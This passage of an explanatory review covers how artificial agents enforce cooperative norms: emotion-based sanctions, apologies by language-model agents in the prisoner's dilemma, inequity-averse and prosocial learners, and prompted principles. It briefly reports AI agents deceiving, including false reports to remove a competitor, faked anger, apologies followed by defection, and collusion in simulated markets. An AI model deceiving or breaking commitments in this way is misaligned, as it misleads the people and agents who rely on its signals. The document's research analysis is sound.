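The norm took hold after about 100 steps among Noe agents and about 1,500 in the sanctioning society. Tzeng and colleagues express the differences as Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of one group. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Noe did better than the sanctioning society on compliance (Δ = 13.7) and deaths (15.5), but worse on waiting time (76.7). These values are so large mainly because runs of the same simulation hardly vary. They show that the differences are not due to chance, but not that the differences would matter in practice. The paper also prints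 a p-value of 8.45 for the difference in health, but a p-value cannot exceed 1.

About 42 per cent of the agents in the sanctioning society had died, which shortened the queue for the survivors. The society's short waits and good health are therefore not signs of success. Noe agents waited as long as obedient agents and died about as often, so emotions achieved nearly the same result as making violations impossible.

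But the comparison does not isolate emotion, because Noe agents also estimated consequences and sanctioning agents did not. Tzeng and colleagues blame the deaths in the sanctioning society on this lack of foresight, since agents that learnt to wait starved while others pushed ahead of them. Yet foresight can't have saved many Noe agents compared with plain obedience, because obedient agents don't weigh consequences and had only 1.3 more deaths on average. The most dangerous situation may be a long period in which some agents wait and others don't. If so, Noe agents benefited from adopting the norm quickly, and that speed could be due to emotions, foresight or both. Adding foresight to the sanctioning agents would help to separate the two effects.

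### Is a numerical emotion a small fine?

For the violator, an angry reaction worth −1 is the same as a fine of 1. If the amplifier doubled the value of complying from 1 to 2 and of violating from −1 to −2, a referee could do the same by doubling rewards and fines. The learner's built-in penalty for each token it kept was also equivalent to a fine.

The emotions in this simulation differ from material sanctions in how agents deliver them. Agents lose nothing by sending them, so no agent gains by leaving enforcement to others. Every agent that sees a violation also sends them immediately. A programmer could give fines the same properties, so the simulation is better evidence for sanctions that are immediate and take nothing from the sender than for emotion.

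Sanctions that use none of the sender's resources are also easy to fake. Noe agents always express their true emotions and read others' emotions correctly. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if agents want to deceive. Suppose five honest witnesses each express anger worth −1 at anyone who jumps the queue, so a violator loses 5 and a complier loses nothing. If two more agents express anger only at those who wait, hoping to drive them out of the line, compliers lose 2, and the gap between violating and complying shrinks from 5 to 3. Five such agents would eliminate the gap. Ye and Steinhardt's language-model agents made false reports when removing a competitor helped them, and faking anger would be even easier because nobody checks it.

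### Apologies and what follows them

Violators can also fake remorse. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents that apologise go on to cooperate. They told pairs of agents running the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also offer compensation by taking over some of the other's penalty points.

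The table covers agents that had defected against a cooperator. The first column of figures comes from the experiment without compensation, and the other two come from the experiment with compensation.

| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Offered compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
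| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the agent would cooperate. Claude's apologies were somewhat informative, since Claude cooperated only 41 per cent of the time when it had not apologised. An apology from Mistral could be a bad sign. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49 per cent of cases if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it had not. When it had no information about earlier rounds, Mistral also apologised every time its partner had exploited it, and both agents then defected in all 30 of those cases.

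Compensation did not make apologies more reliable for Claude. Both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 cases with compensation and in 9 of 16 without it. Von Scheve and colleagues' account suggests that costly signals are more sincere, so compensation should have helped. However, the cost may have meant little, because the transfer changed only the displayed result of a past round and the experiment ended after the next choice.

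Agents can break promises by mistake. In some messages, Claude described the defecting option as cooperation, so it may have confused the two. Because Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents choose whether to apologise, their figures show what apologies predict but not their effects. They also did not compare apologies with fines. A platform would still be wise to check each model's record before reducing penalties for agents that apologise.

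### Learners that dislike inequality

A designer can skip the expression of emotion and build its supposed effect into a learner's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

subjective reward = own reward − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which others are behind

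Both averages cover all other agents. The α average counts agents who are not ahead as zero, and the β average counts agents who are not behind as zero. The researchers compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Both terms are intrinsic rewards in the engineering sense.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With β at 0.5, guilt subtracts half of that lead and leaves the defector with 2.5, less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating. Any β above 0.4 makes cooperation the better response to a cooperator. Guilt doesn't change the best response to a defector, because an agent that also defects gets 1 instead of 0 and has no lead to feel guilty about. An agent with β at 0.5 therefore does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time.

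Envy alone makes cooperation less attractive in this game. With α at 0.5, a cooperator facing a defector gets 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5, which is even further below the 1 it could get by defecting. Envy can help only if the agent can punish the partner who is ahead.

Hughes and colleagues tested these terms in two video-game worlds with five learners each. In both, agents ate apples worth 1 point and could fire a beam that took 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from its target. Because apples arrive at different times, each agent compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded. These running totals also explain why the guilt weight, β, could be as low as 0.05 in their best settings. If a total kept 95 per cent of its value at each step, an apple eaten by the leading agent would add about 20 points to its lead, summed over time, and the total guilt would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, as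 much as the apple was worth.

In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier, guilt led two of the five agents to clean regularly, and the group collected far more than ordinary learners did, without relying on fines. Envy did not help, since an idle agent does not directly learn from being fined that cleaning brings rewards.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare. Guilt improved results only slightly there. Envy improved them much more, even when just one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. With α at 5 and only one other agent, for example, an envious agent that was 10 apples behind would lose 50 points per step to envy. It could remove the other agent's lead by firing once, which would take 1 point from its own score. Envy thus solves second-order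 free-riding by giving agents a reason to punish, but enforcement still depends on material fines, and the group lost a large share of its apples' value to them.

Delaying guilt in Cleanup or envy in Harvest removed the benefit. Immediate guilt helps a learner connect eating apples now with a shortage much later, just as a taboo helped Köster and colleagues' agents avoid a berry whose poison acted slowly.

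Guilty agents did badly in mixed groups. A group cooperated only if it had many of them, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as quite exploitable. The same trait appears in a two-player test where one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send the remaining ones to the other. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but guilty agents did, even though pressing it could only reduce their own score. The method also requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which agents from different owners may conceal or misreport.

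### Learners that value others' rewards

Another approach is to give agents a direct interest in what others receive. Psychologists call the way a person tends to divide resources between themselves and others their social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built such preferences into learners and trained them in two social dilemmas. Groups with mixed orientations developed more varied behaviour than uniform groups, and their members appeared to learn effective policies that worked in a wider range of situations.

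In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) extended the result to dilemmas with other incentive structures. They also trained new agents to respond as well as possible to these varied partners. In some situations, the new agents coped better with partners they had never met, apparently because they had learnt to adjust to each partner's behaviour. This adaptability is useful to a designer who cannot choose the other agents, but it doesn't necessarily make an agent cooperative.

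The simplest way to represent concern for others is to add a fraction of the partner's payoff to the agent's own. The table compares this with guilt, envy and a fine of 3 for every defection. Each cell lists the value to the agent of the better action first and the alternative second.

| Agent | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects (5 against 3) | Defects (1 against 0) |
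| Envious, α = 0.5 | Defects (5 against 3) | Defects (1 against −2.5) |
| Guilty, β = 0.5 | Cooperates (3 against 2.5) | Defects (1 against 0) |
| Adds 0.7 of the partner's payoff | Cooperates (5.1 against 5) | Cooperates (3.5 against 1.7) |
| Selfish but fined 3 for defecting | Cooperates (3 against 2) | Cooperates (0 against −2) |

Concern for others and the fine both lead agents to cooperate unconditionally, but concern alone leaves them open to exploitation by a selfish stranger. The concerned agent keeps cooperating and gets 0 every time, while the stranger defects and gets 5. If the fine applies to everyone, the stranger also has a reason to cooperate. A sanction can therefore influence agents built by other people, even though designers can build values only into their own.

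Guilt offers some protection from exploitation, since a guilty agent that recognises a defector will defect too. But two guilty agents will both defect if each expects the other to. Stronger guilt makes this less likely but also makes the agent easier to exploit. With β at 1, it will cooperate even if only 30 per cent of its partners do. It then earns an average actual payoff of 0.9 per round, against 2.2 for a selfish agent facing the same partners.

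Material incentives also did better in one direct comparison in Cleanup, where Yang and colleagues' learning agents, which reward each other, outperformed inequality-averse learners. Guilt does have the advantage of not requiring agents to reward each other.

### Principles in language-model agents

A principle in a language model's prompt is a weaker form of value than a term in a learner's reward, because no calculation forces the model to act on it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues provide the closest comparison with material sanctions. In their simulated markets, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect, but a published system of penalties did.

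Instructions can matter more when no real penalty competes with them. In Zaman and colleagues' games, instructions outweighed an incentive that the prompt only restated, but not a penalty that the program deducted. Neither study establishes how large a fine a stated principle could replace.

Training could give a model more durable values than a prompt. Ye and Steinhardt's violators were trained on unrelated bad material, which is evidence that training can weaken compliance across different settings. A separate experiment would need to test whether training on prosocial examples strengthens compliance as broadly, and whether its effect withstands temptation as well as that of a fine. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did not work harder for outcomes they preferred is a reason for caution.

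Agents with good values must also survive competition. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate (2025)* has prosocial and antisocial language-model agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under evolutionary pressure, to estimate which behaviour a population would settle on. Similar pressure could arise in a real market if users switched to whichever agents earned them the most. An agent whose conscience lowers its earnings would then lose users, much as Odouard and colleagues' internalisers became rarer once their groups were highly cooperative. Fining violators would reduce the advantage of agents without a conscience, and so could help the others stay in use.
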